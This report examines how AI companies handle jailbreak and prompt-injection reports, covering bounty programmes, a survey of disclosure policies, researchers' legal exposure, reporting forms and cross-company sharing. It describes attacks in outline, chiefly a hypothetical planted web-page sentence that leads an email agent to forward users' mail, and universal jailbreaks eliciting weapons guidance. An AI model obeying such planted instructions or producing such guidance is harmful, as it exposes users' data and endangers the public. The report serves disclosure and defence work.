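Anthropic first gave invited researchers early access to an unreleased safeguard system in 2024, offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field. Anthropic (2025) ran another round in May 2025, with rewards of up to $25,000, on an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for content forbidden by a list of written principles. Researchers attacked the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved them to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. Testing before release lets a company repair a safeguard before customers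 can attack it, but the results may not hold when the company uses that safeguard on a different model.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the current version, which has no closing date and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted participants get free access to the classifiers and model that Anthropic's customers use, and to a confidential set of harmful biological questions. Staff grade the model's answers for detail and accuracy and pay on a sliding scale. Anthropic also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks, so even a failed jailbreak, which earns the tester nothing, can be useful to the company.

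Companies may be raising rewards because universal jailbreaks are getting harder to find, but also because their models have become more capable, so that a jailbreak could do more damage. A contest without a winner does not prove that the safeguards are strong, since the best attackers may have stayed away. Rewards and contest results are hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried, how long they spent and how many succeeded. There is some evidence that universal jailbreaks are still plentiful in some models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them, which combined simple public techniques, found tens to hundreds of them in two of four leading models.

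Anthropic has taken a more open approach to jailbreaks for cyberattacks. When it put its Claude Fable 5 model back on sale in 2026 after a suspension, it launched a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, and finders may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

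Accounts differ on whether this programme pays. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, a summary on a news aggregator, calls it a bug bounty, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unpaid. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention money. The programme was probably unpaid when it opened, because a company offering rewards would normally advertise them, and people often use "bug bounty" loosely for anything on HackerOne.

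Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because the US government had pressured it over Fable 5, and the timing fits. But Anthropic also has a practical reason to vet people for the biology programme, because it gives them a list of dangerous questions that it could hardly publish.

| Programme | What it covers | Who can take part | Main test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
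| OpenAI security bounty | Flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | The public | Severity, with a bonus for a reliable demonstration | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other misuse | The public | Prompt injections must work at least 50% of the time | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Vetted applicants | A fixed set of questions | $50,000 |
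| Anthropic classifier bounty | New universal jailbreaks | Vetted applicants | A confidential set of biological questions | $35,000 |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Cyber jailbreaks | The public | Anthropic's own review | Probably none |

### What 264 companies accept

Most AI companies offer much less than this. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) gives a fuller account of the survey of 264 companies that Piao and colleagues presented at USENIX Security, an academic conference, in 2026. They took the companies from lists of products in nine AI-related categories, kept by the market research firm Gartner. They then looked for each company's policy through search engines, on bounty platforms, and in the files where websites publish security contacts.

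Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no discoverable way to report a flaw, not even a security email address. Another 40% ran bounties and 16% had unpaid disclosure programmes. The remaining 21 companies (8%) gave only a contact address or a similar channel. Gartner's lists favour established products, so reporting channels are probably rarer among small firms that build on somebody else's model.

Forty-eight companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that make the underlying models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel. Among platforms for data science and machine learning, 68% had no reporting channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a chatbot on the open internet.

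A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report of an AI flaw. The policy for Cursor, a programming assistant, didn't mention AI, but its maker fixed a prompt injection flaw that could make the assistant run an attacker's code. HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd have added AI categories to their reporting forms, so a finder can report an AI flaw to a company that has never said whether it wants such reports.

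Piao and colleagues then counted how often the 48 companies that mentioned AI listed particular types of flaw as in or out of scope. Model extraction means copying a model or its secrets, for instance by asking it many questions. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
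| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The sample is small. Jailbreaks were in scope in three of 11 mentions (27%), and one more company accepting them would have raised the share to 33%. But the pattern makes sense. Companies readily accept a report that an attacker can reach another customer's data, and are much less willing to accept one that the model produced output it shouldn't have. A finder whose prompt injection leaks private files should therefore describe the leak first.

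Bounty programmes generally pay at least as much for AI flaws as for conventional ones. Of 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same rates as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional flaws.

Piao and colleagues checked whether the policies matched the harm AI was doing by using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures that journalists, researchers and users submit. They linked about 320 incidents up to December 2024 to companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these incidents and misinformation for another 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft wrote at length in their policies about model theft and inputs designed to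 make a model err, which together made up less than a tenth of the incidents.

Some of this mismatch comes from the database, because newspapers report on chatbots that insult people, while thieves who copy models have good reason to keep quiet. Bounties were also never meant to cover every kind of harm, and Piao and colleagues don't argue that they should start paying for reports of misinformation. They recommend that companies at least track these problems through separate reporting channels and by monitoring how people use their products.

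The survey records policy changes only up to August 2025. At that time, OpenAI was among eight companies that directed reports of AI problems to a separate channel without offering a reward, but it opened its safety bounty seven months later.

### The argument over excluding jailbreaks

When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it asked people to report model safety problems through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that these are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google still excludes jailbreaks from its rewards. According to Piao and colleagues, Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. It does accept reports of model extraction, because a model's weights and design are valuable intellectual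 property.

The argument about sessions doesn't work when a user gets instructions for a weapon, because the victims would be people outside the chat. It makes sense in ordinary web security, where a trick that people can play only on themselves harms nobody else, and when a user gets a chatbot to swear.

Excluding flaws because a complete fix is infeasible would rule out too much. Nobody knows a complete fix for prompt injection either, yet it is in scope in ten of the survey's 14 mentions of it. A partial fix can still be worth paying for if it makes attacks rarer or more expensive.

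Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's related claim that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. They say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If so, even a few good reports would be valuable.

Google prefers users to report bad answers inside the product, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried that. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. Another form let them report illegal content, with a notice that Google might take no action. Both routes deal with a single answer, and neither has a place to explain the method that produced it. The method is what matters in a universal jailbreak, because anyone who has it can produce any number of bad answers.

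A separate email address doesn't guarantee a substantive reply either. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model problems from its bounty and asks people to report them by email to its safety team. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this dispute, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They also slightly overstate their case when they write that a researcher outside the private programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic does not pay for jailbreaks under its public rules, but it gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough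 detail to repeat the problem.

A better reason to exclude jailbreaks is the number of reports a company might receive. Anyone with access to a chatbot can get an answer that breaks some rule, and staff could spend all day reading reports of trivial violations. But a company could deal with this by accepting only universal jailbreaks. The finder would submit the method, and staff would test it on dangerous questions that they keep secret. The company wouldn't need to vet finders, though staff would still have to weed out methods that don't work.

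### British advice on running a programme

Advice from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) on reporting ways to bypass safeguards covers both paid and unpaid programmes. In AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, the two agencies ask how far cyber security methods can help. Professional Security reports that they drew partly on AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents.

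They want a programme to have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. OpenAI's list of questions defines this well, while a general invitation to report "unsafe" behaviour would leave finders and staff to argue about each case. They also advise companies to look for weaknesses and deal with them before opening a programme. Otherwise the company may pay outsiders for flaws that its own staff could easily have found.

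Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing as ways to achieve this. A screenshot usually shows only the end of a chatbot conversation, but an identifier attached to the conversation could lead staff to the exact exchange, including earlier messages the finder might forget to mention.

The agencies warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, that a company needs sound basic security before starting a programme, and that having one doesn't in itself make a model safer. A company could publish excellent rules and pay promptly without fixing the jailbreaks reported to it.

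They left open what incentives participants need and how public a programme should be. Anthropic now has a paid programme for biology with vetted participants and an open, probably unpaid one for cyberattacks. Comparing the valid reports each receives would give a first indication of how much pay and openness matter, though the two subjects attract different people, which might affect the results more than the programmes' rules do.

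## Legal protection for researchers who test AI systems

Many AI companies forbid users to bypass their safeguards, so a researcher who tries a jailbreak often breaks the terms of service. Bug bounty programs permit the tests they cover. If a test isn't covered, the company could close the researcher's account or sue her, and prosecutors might treat the test as hacking. The model might also produce material that it is a crime to possess.

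### Losing the account

Account closure is probably the most likely of these penalties. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a decision on whether AI researchers needed an exemption from copyright law, records two examples. One team left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main study of jailbreaks, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. The image-generator company Midjourney twice banned a researcher after he reported early results for an article on visual plagiarism, but he opened two more accounts and finished the work.

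The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, told the Office that companies may also block a person's email address, IP address and credit card. Academic researchers said that a ban also stops any other research that depends on the account, so the risk of one can deter people from testing. They said outside testing has concentrated on Meta's open models because researchers can download the weights and test them on their own computers.

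Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a 2024 assessment of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The researchers who carried out the assessment want companies to promise both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that the legal one would shield some research from liability, and the technical one would stop companies from penalising researchers when enforcing their terms. The technical safe harbour matters because a company that has agreed not to sue a researcher can still block her access.

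### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not exceeded his access when he searched a police database in return for money, because he had a right to use the database, even if using it for that purpose broke other rules.

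By the same reasoning, a user who types a jailbreak into her own chat window is misusing access she already has. This argument is good but not certain, because the court left open whether a contract alone can make part of a computer off limits. The argument is much weaker if her text makes the system reveal another customer's records. Another part of the CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without permission by sending a command. Planting a sentence that makes an agent delete someone's files might fall under this provision, although the sentence is plain English.

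In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, defines such research as testing done solely to find or correct a security flaw, designed to avoid harm, and with the results used mainly to make products or their users safer. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge, whatever the person's reason. Someone who knowingly gets into a closed part of a computer, such as other users' email, can still face charges.

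The definition covers "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may leave out tests for bias or false statements. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". However, the second part of the policy covers some of these tests. For example, if a researcher sends a chatbot 10,000 invented job applications to see whether it marks down one ethnic group, that part covers her as long as she uses her own account and breaks only the terms of service. She would need the research definition only if the study involved getting past a real barrier.

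Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the Justice Department's policy does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, so companies can still sue. The department could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress. After the copyright decision of October 2024, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reported that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne was still waiting for further guidance in 2026.

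Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to do something in order to gain access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is authorised if someone entitled to control it consents. A chatbot's users have consent to send it text, but a prosecutor could argue that this consent doesn't cover jailbreaks that the usage policy forbids, or at least doesn't cover obtaining data that the company meant to keep from them. As originally passed, the act had no defence for good-faith research. In a February 2026 letter, HackerOne (2026) asked the British government to promote safe harbours for AI security research. A company's safe harbour would help because it is a form of consent.

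### Anti-circumvention law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and good-faith security research already has one. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported him and asked for the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too.

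The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, backed an exemption for AI research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, nevertheless recommended against an exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

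The Register refused mainly because she thought section 1201 did not apply to what the researchers had described. She went through three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A login system does control access, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But a banned researcher who opens a new account gives the system a valid password. Most of the trial courts that had considered the question held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
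- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher whose program waits longer after each error message is trying to stay within the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do this.
- **Safeguards.** A lock opens only to someone with the right key, whereas an almost unlimited variety of prompts get past a chatbot's filters and produce an answer. The system also appeared to process a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

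The Register thought the research would probably count as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. But an exemption would not have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts, the obstacle that researchers complained about most.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which worked on the case through the Hacking Policy Council, says researchers can now cite the Office's reasons for the refusal if a company threatens them under section 1201. The Center counts prompt injection among the techniques the Office cleared. That may well be right, but the Office analyzed jailbreak prompts and said repeatedly that the record was thin. Courts can also disagree with the Office. The Center says section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that has no security purpose.

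The next round has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the Register announced that she intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The Office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

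### When the output is illegal

None of these policies helps a researcher whose test produces illegal material. The Hacking Policy Council gave synthetic child abuse material as one example of the harmful output that researchers look for. But making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in the US and Britain, and in both countries this can include realistic computer-generated images.

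US federal law has a narrow defence for someone who possessed fewer than three child sexual abuse images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the authorities. This might cover a tester who generated one by accident, but it would not cover one who generated a hundred to measure how often a safeguard fails. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise particular organisations, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, to test whether AI systems can generate these images.

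In Britain, it is also a crime under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research and journalism count as reasonable excuses under the act, so a university researcher who gets bomb-making instructions out of a model has a firmer defence than a hobbyist who runs the same test.

No company can give permission to possess illegal images. Sending one to the company as proof could also count as distributing it, so a report should describe the method and leave the image out.

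### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies on its platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits each adopting company to exempt good-faith research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service that would interfere with it. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even if she bypasses technological measures that protect the system. If somebody else takes her to court, the company will, at her request, make known that she was doing good-faith research.

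The text does not explicitly guarantee that a researcher's account will stay open. It exempts her from the terms, which implies that the company should not punish her for breaking them, but an automated system may suspend her account before anyone at the company knows she is a researcher.

The researcher must test in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use what she learns mainly to make the system or its users safer. She may lose her protection if she withholds her findings until the company pays, causes unnecessary damage, takes sensitive data or copies the system to build a competing product. HackerOne's definition of good-faith research is broader than the Justice Department's because it covers tests for any "unintended outcome", which would include bias.

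The company's promises of legal protection cover research that someone reports while its programme is active. It isn't clear whether they also cover someone who tests for a month and finds nothing, so a cautious researcher would report failed attempts too. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers, says that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards. It says the two sides should look to best practices if they disagree, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

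It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne's older safe harbour, which covers conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The launch announcement lists Anthropic and General Motors among HackerOne's customers, but neither it nor CyberScoop names any company that has adopted the AI version. Researchers can check whether a company has adopted it by looking for a badge on the company's programme page. Anthropic's own disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, protects testing whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, which is narrower than HackerOne's wording.

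A company can give permission only for systems that it owns or controls. This permission gives testers some protection under criminal law, because prosecutors would struggle to show that access was unauthorised when the owner had allowed it, but prosecutors still decide whether to bring charges. Other companies also keep their rights. If the travel company adopted the safe harbour for its booking assistant, the developer of the underlying model could still ban a tester for breaking the developer's rules.

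GitHub, which hosts software projects, addresses part of this problem in its bug bounty terms. Before it shares details of a report with another affected company, it tells the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against her.

### One planted sentence, two tests

Suppose a company that has adopted HackerOne's text sells an agent that reads web pages and handles users' email. A researcher opens two accounts and fills them with invented messages. She then puts up a web page containing an instruction for any agent to forward its user's latest email to her, and tells nobody the address. She sends the agent on her first account to the page, and it forwards an invented message.

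She then posts the same sentence in a hotel review on a popular travel site to see whether it works on real users, and strangers' emails begin to arrive.

| Possible trouble | Private page, her own accounts | Public review |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit by the agent's company | The company has promised not to sue | The promise probably doesn't apply, because she took strangers' data |
| Loss of her account | The exemption should protect her, though an automatic suspension is possible | The company can close it |
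| US hacking charge | Justice Department policy is against charging her | The policy gives little help, because she obtained other users' email |
| British hacking charge | The company has consented to her test | Its consent doesn't cover strangers' email |
| Section 1201 claim | Unlikely to succeed on the Copyright Office's reasoning | Equally unlikely |
| Claims by other people | Nobody else is affected | The travel site and the strangers have promised her nothing |

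Putting a harmless instruction in the fake review, such as asking the agent to mention herons, would remove most of the danger from the public test. The researcher would still be changing what strangers see, and posting the review probably breaks the travel site's rules. Agents from other companies might also read it, and those companies may not have adopted any safe harbour.

The public test would add little evidence anyway, because she can repeat the attack on her own second account as often as she needs to. If she wants to know how the agent behaves on a busy public page, she can ask the company to run the test with its own accounts.

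### The risk of protecting attackers

ACT, a trade association for app developers, told the Copyright Office that the proposed AI exemption had no clear limits and could damage "all software markets". Two groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that it would cover any player with AI in it and so help pirates. The Office instead considered a much narrower exemption, for trustworthiness research on generative AI that companies run on their own servers, so the concern about disc players did not apply.

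A tighter definition of good-faith research is less useful to an AI company watching its own logs, because a researcher and a criminal may send exactly the same jailbreak, and a criminal who gets caught can claim to be a researcher. The Justice Department and HackerOne both address this by judging conduct. Someone who finds a flaw and uses it for extortion is not acting in good faith, even if she calls herself a researcher. The Knight First Amendment Institute's proposal likewise makes protection depend on meeting duties to preserve privacy and prevent harm.

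These tests of good faith work best after the research is done, when there is evidence of what the person did with the results. A promise not to sue good-faith researchers therefore carries little risk for a company, since it can still sue anyone who acted in bad faith. A promise never to suspend their accounts is much riskier, because an attacker could go on extracting weapons instructions while staff tried to identify him.

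A company could instead suspend a suspicious account at once and restore it quickly if the user shows they were doing research. Part of the Hacking Policy Council's complaint was that researchers feared suspension with no chance to appeal. Universities could also vouch for researchers before they start, which would spare them the suspension. Independent testers often have no institution to vouch for them, so they would still depend on appeals.

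## Delivering and checking a report

A researcher who has permission to test still has to convince the company's staff that the flaw is real. They didn't see her trigger it, and the product may have changed by the time they read her report.

### What the staff need to know

Take the agent that forwarded an invented email after reading the researcher's private web page. Suppose it did this in 14 of 40 tries. Her notes might contain only the planted sentence and a few screenshots, and nobody at the company could do much with those. A useful report would include the following:

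| What to report | In this case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The full name shown on the website, with the date and time of each try | A newer version may behave differently |
| Access route | The company's own website, used from Germany | The phone app or another company's product may add different instructions and classifiers, and the country affects which laws apply |
| Settings | Web browsing and email on, memory off | The attack needs both tools, and a remembered chat could change the result |
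| Full transcript | Every message, the text of the web page and each tool request | An early message that seemed harmless may have caused the failure |
| Session identifier | The code attached to each conversation | Staff can find the exchange in their own logs |
| Success rate | 14 of 40 tries, each in a new conversation | Staff know how often to try before they give up |
| Expected behaviour | The agent should have summarised the page and sent nothing | Staff can see which rule the finder thinks it broke |
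| Publication | Nobody else knows, and she plans a talk in March | A flaw that is already public is more urgent |

Users of a model's API, the interface for other programs, can often set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, so an attack that works at one temperature may fail at another.

A report that gives only the model's name is too vague. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People use it through Anthropic's website, the API or other companies' products, such as Cursor. Developers told them that repairing a flaw requires knowing the version, access route and location, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

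When the report arrives, someone at the company opens a ticket to track the problem. They check that the flaw is in scope and that nobody has reported it before. Then they repeat the attack with the researcher's exact text and settings, using the reported success rate to decide how many times to try.

Once the attack works, staff can change one thing at a time, such as trying a different web page, a new account or the latest version of the model. The results help them decide who should deal with the flaw. If the agent obeys planted text almost anywhere, the ticket goes to the people who train the model. If it fails only because it can forward mail without asking, the product's engineers can fix that. Staff confirm the ticket once they have seen the failure themselves or found it in the logs.

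### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in a study presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Four of the systems belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, which handle ordinary security flaws, run three more. The other five, including the AI Incident Database and a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cover AI systems from any company. Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them at AI developers.

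They found five problems. The most basic is that people who find flaws don't know where to report them. Many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and fewer still knew of CERT/CC. Finders also had trouble learning what would happen to a report, or whether they could stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 systems allow.

A finder who locates a reporting form may still be unable to tell whether it covers the flaw. Google, for example, sorts prompt-based attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its rewards programme. Reporting systems also classify harm differently, which makes it difficult to move a report from one to another.

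The third problem is which questions the forms include. OpenAI's security form has seven fields and MITRE's has 53. A short form is easier to finish, while a long one can save staff from writing back with questions. But the long forms don't necessarily include the right questions. People who receive reports said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public, and only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include that question.

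The fourth problem is that reports tend to stay with the organisation that first receives them. Eight of the systems have some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass them to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The finder then has to enter much the same information in several forms, and may give up after the first.

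Finally, only the AI Incident Database gives finders guidance on child sexual abuse material.

Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so their review does not cover OpenAI's safety bounty or Anthropic's programme for Fable 5. Most of the people they consulted work in North America or Europe.

### How FLARE-AI works

Their answer to these problems is FLARE-AI, a free, open-source, eight-step form that lets a finder write one report and send it to several places.

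The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form does not accept the report and directs the user to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The flaw in the email agent has harmed nobody, but an attacker could exploit it, so the researcher would file a vulnerability report.

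She then names the affected system and, if she wishes, herself. The form links to the developer's policies so that she can point to the rule she thinks the system broke. She selects the kinds of harm before describing the flaw in detail, because people who tried early versions found that this order helped them write the description. She rates the harm to one person and to society separately, because a chatbot that flatters its users may do each of them little damage but still matter a great deal if millions of people use it.

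FLARE-AI's form has only six compulsory fields, though a thorough report can fill 30. In the last step, the researcher downloads the report. FLARE-AI stores nothing unless she chooses to send it. If she does, the form suggests recipients based on her answers, from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and delivers the report to their official email addresses or directly into their software. The report is machine-readable, so CERT/CC, for instance, can receive it in the layout it already uses.

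Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps staff check them faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research. So far, they have watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws the researchers had already found, and fixed the wording and missing options that caused trouble. FLARE-AI collects more kinds of information than any other system in their comparison, but they chose which kinds to count.

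Making reports easier to send may also create work, since a mistaken report could waste an hour at each of ten companies instead of just one. Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted expected many near-copies of the same report, with slightly different prompts, and suggested using software to group them by meaning.

### A jailbreak that works on several companies' models

A finder who has a universal jailbreak that works on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI should tell all four, ideally on the same day, since a leak from one would expose the others. If the jailbreak also works on a model whose weights anyone can download, she should tell that developer too, but the developer's fix won't reach the copies that other people already run.

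The order in which she contacts the companies can matter. Under OpenAI's rules for its biology bounty, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). Anthropic's classifier bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements don't clearly allow a finder to report the same jailbreak to a second company. She would therefore be wise to get written permission before submitting anything, or to start with a channel that requires no agreement, even if it doesn't pay.

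CERT/CC could take over much of this work. It would identify and contact all the affected companies and set one publication date, as it did for the seven companies with the Secure Boot flaw. The companies wouldn't need to deal with one another directly, and the finder could remain anonymous. No company could block publication by staying silent, because CERT/CC can publish without a vendor's agreement.

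The power to publish is less useful when the flaw is a dangerous jailbreak. Publishing a method for getting weapons instructions could do more harm than the developer's failure to respond, so CERT/CC would probably have to say only that a flaw exists. CERT/CC's experience is also mainly in software, so it would need outside experts to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen was accurate enough to be dangerous.

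AI companies have their own private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. At a hearing in June 2026, its director, Meserole (2026), listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all the members at the time signed an information-sharing agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models, including jailbreaks, threats such as suspected attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

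If our finder reported her jailbreak only to Anthropic, Anthropic could use this agreement to warn OpenAI and Google. Sharing is voluntary, though, and SpaceXAI wasn't on Meserole's list. The finder might never learn who had received her work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and other flaws, and that the Forum intends to try sharing with other companies. It doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or how long each took to reach the other members.

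This may be consistent with Longpre and colleagues, who found little evidence of sharing between competitors. The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so an outside survey would be unlikely to detect them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on how much its members use the agreement, which would help show how much sharing takes place.

They also propose an independent clearinghouse for flaws in AI models, which would have four jobs:

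- It would accept reports all year, after checking the identity of the people who send them.
- It would grade every report by the same published standard, with help from outside specialists.
- It would warn all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo, and help the companies share repairs. For instance, it could store examples that they all use to train classifiers.
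- When the embargo ended, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund to which the companies contribute, and release figures on how many jailbreaks it had received and how long each company took to fix them.

CERT/CC already does much of the third job. The clearinghouse would add specialist judgement, payment and published statistics, and unlike the Forum, it would be open to outsiders. FLARE-AI could send it reports.

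Checking finders' identities would help keep criminals out of the clearinghouse, but it would also put off finders who want to stay anonymous. A body that held working jailbreaks for every major model would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues mention a similar danger in collecting flaws in one place, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. The clearinghouse would depend on the companies' goodwill if they paid for it, and could do little more than CERT/CC does now if they ignored it.

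### Reports that nobody answers

When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, he received an automated reply that didn't show whether anyone had read his report or whether the company would change the model. He and Gleave say they have had to contact people they know inside companies to get attention for their findings, but most people who find flaws don't have such contacts.

Researchers with good contacts at a company still can't control whether or when it fixes a flaw. Gleave reports that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

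Some companies may not reply to reports because they have too few staff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies also have a legal motive to leave reports unacknowledged, citing a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a company that documents a risk may be helping future plaintiffs prove negligence. This is speculation, and ignoring a report may not work as a legal defence, since the finder keeps a dated copy and an automated reply shows that the report arrived.

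When a company doesn't respond to a report of an ordinary software bug, the finder can publish it once the deadline passes. Publishing a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions would be reckless. Its finder can send the report again, ask CERT/CC for help, and tell the public, without giving the method, that the company hasn't answered. But the company knows she has much less leverage than someone who has found an ordinary bug.

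### More reports than staff can check

Even a company that wants to answer every report can check only so many. If staff can handle ten a day and twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a day, and a serious flaw may wait behind several trivial ones. Triage, the checking and ranking of reports, is therefore very important. AI tools have made reports much faster to write, but checking them has not sped up as much.

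The maintainers of curl, a file transfer program, had received 477 reports by October 2024, about six a month, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), a post on founder Daniel Stenberg's blog. They confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, so they had to check six or seven reports for each one they confirmed. Another 92 reports described bugs that had no effect on security, and 311 described no real problem.

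In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, and many were AI-written descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, has listed several remedies that Stenberg tried. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers, people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also mocked bad reports in public, which had some effect, but not enough. In January 2026 he announced that the bounty would end, and it closed on 1 February.

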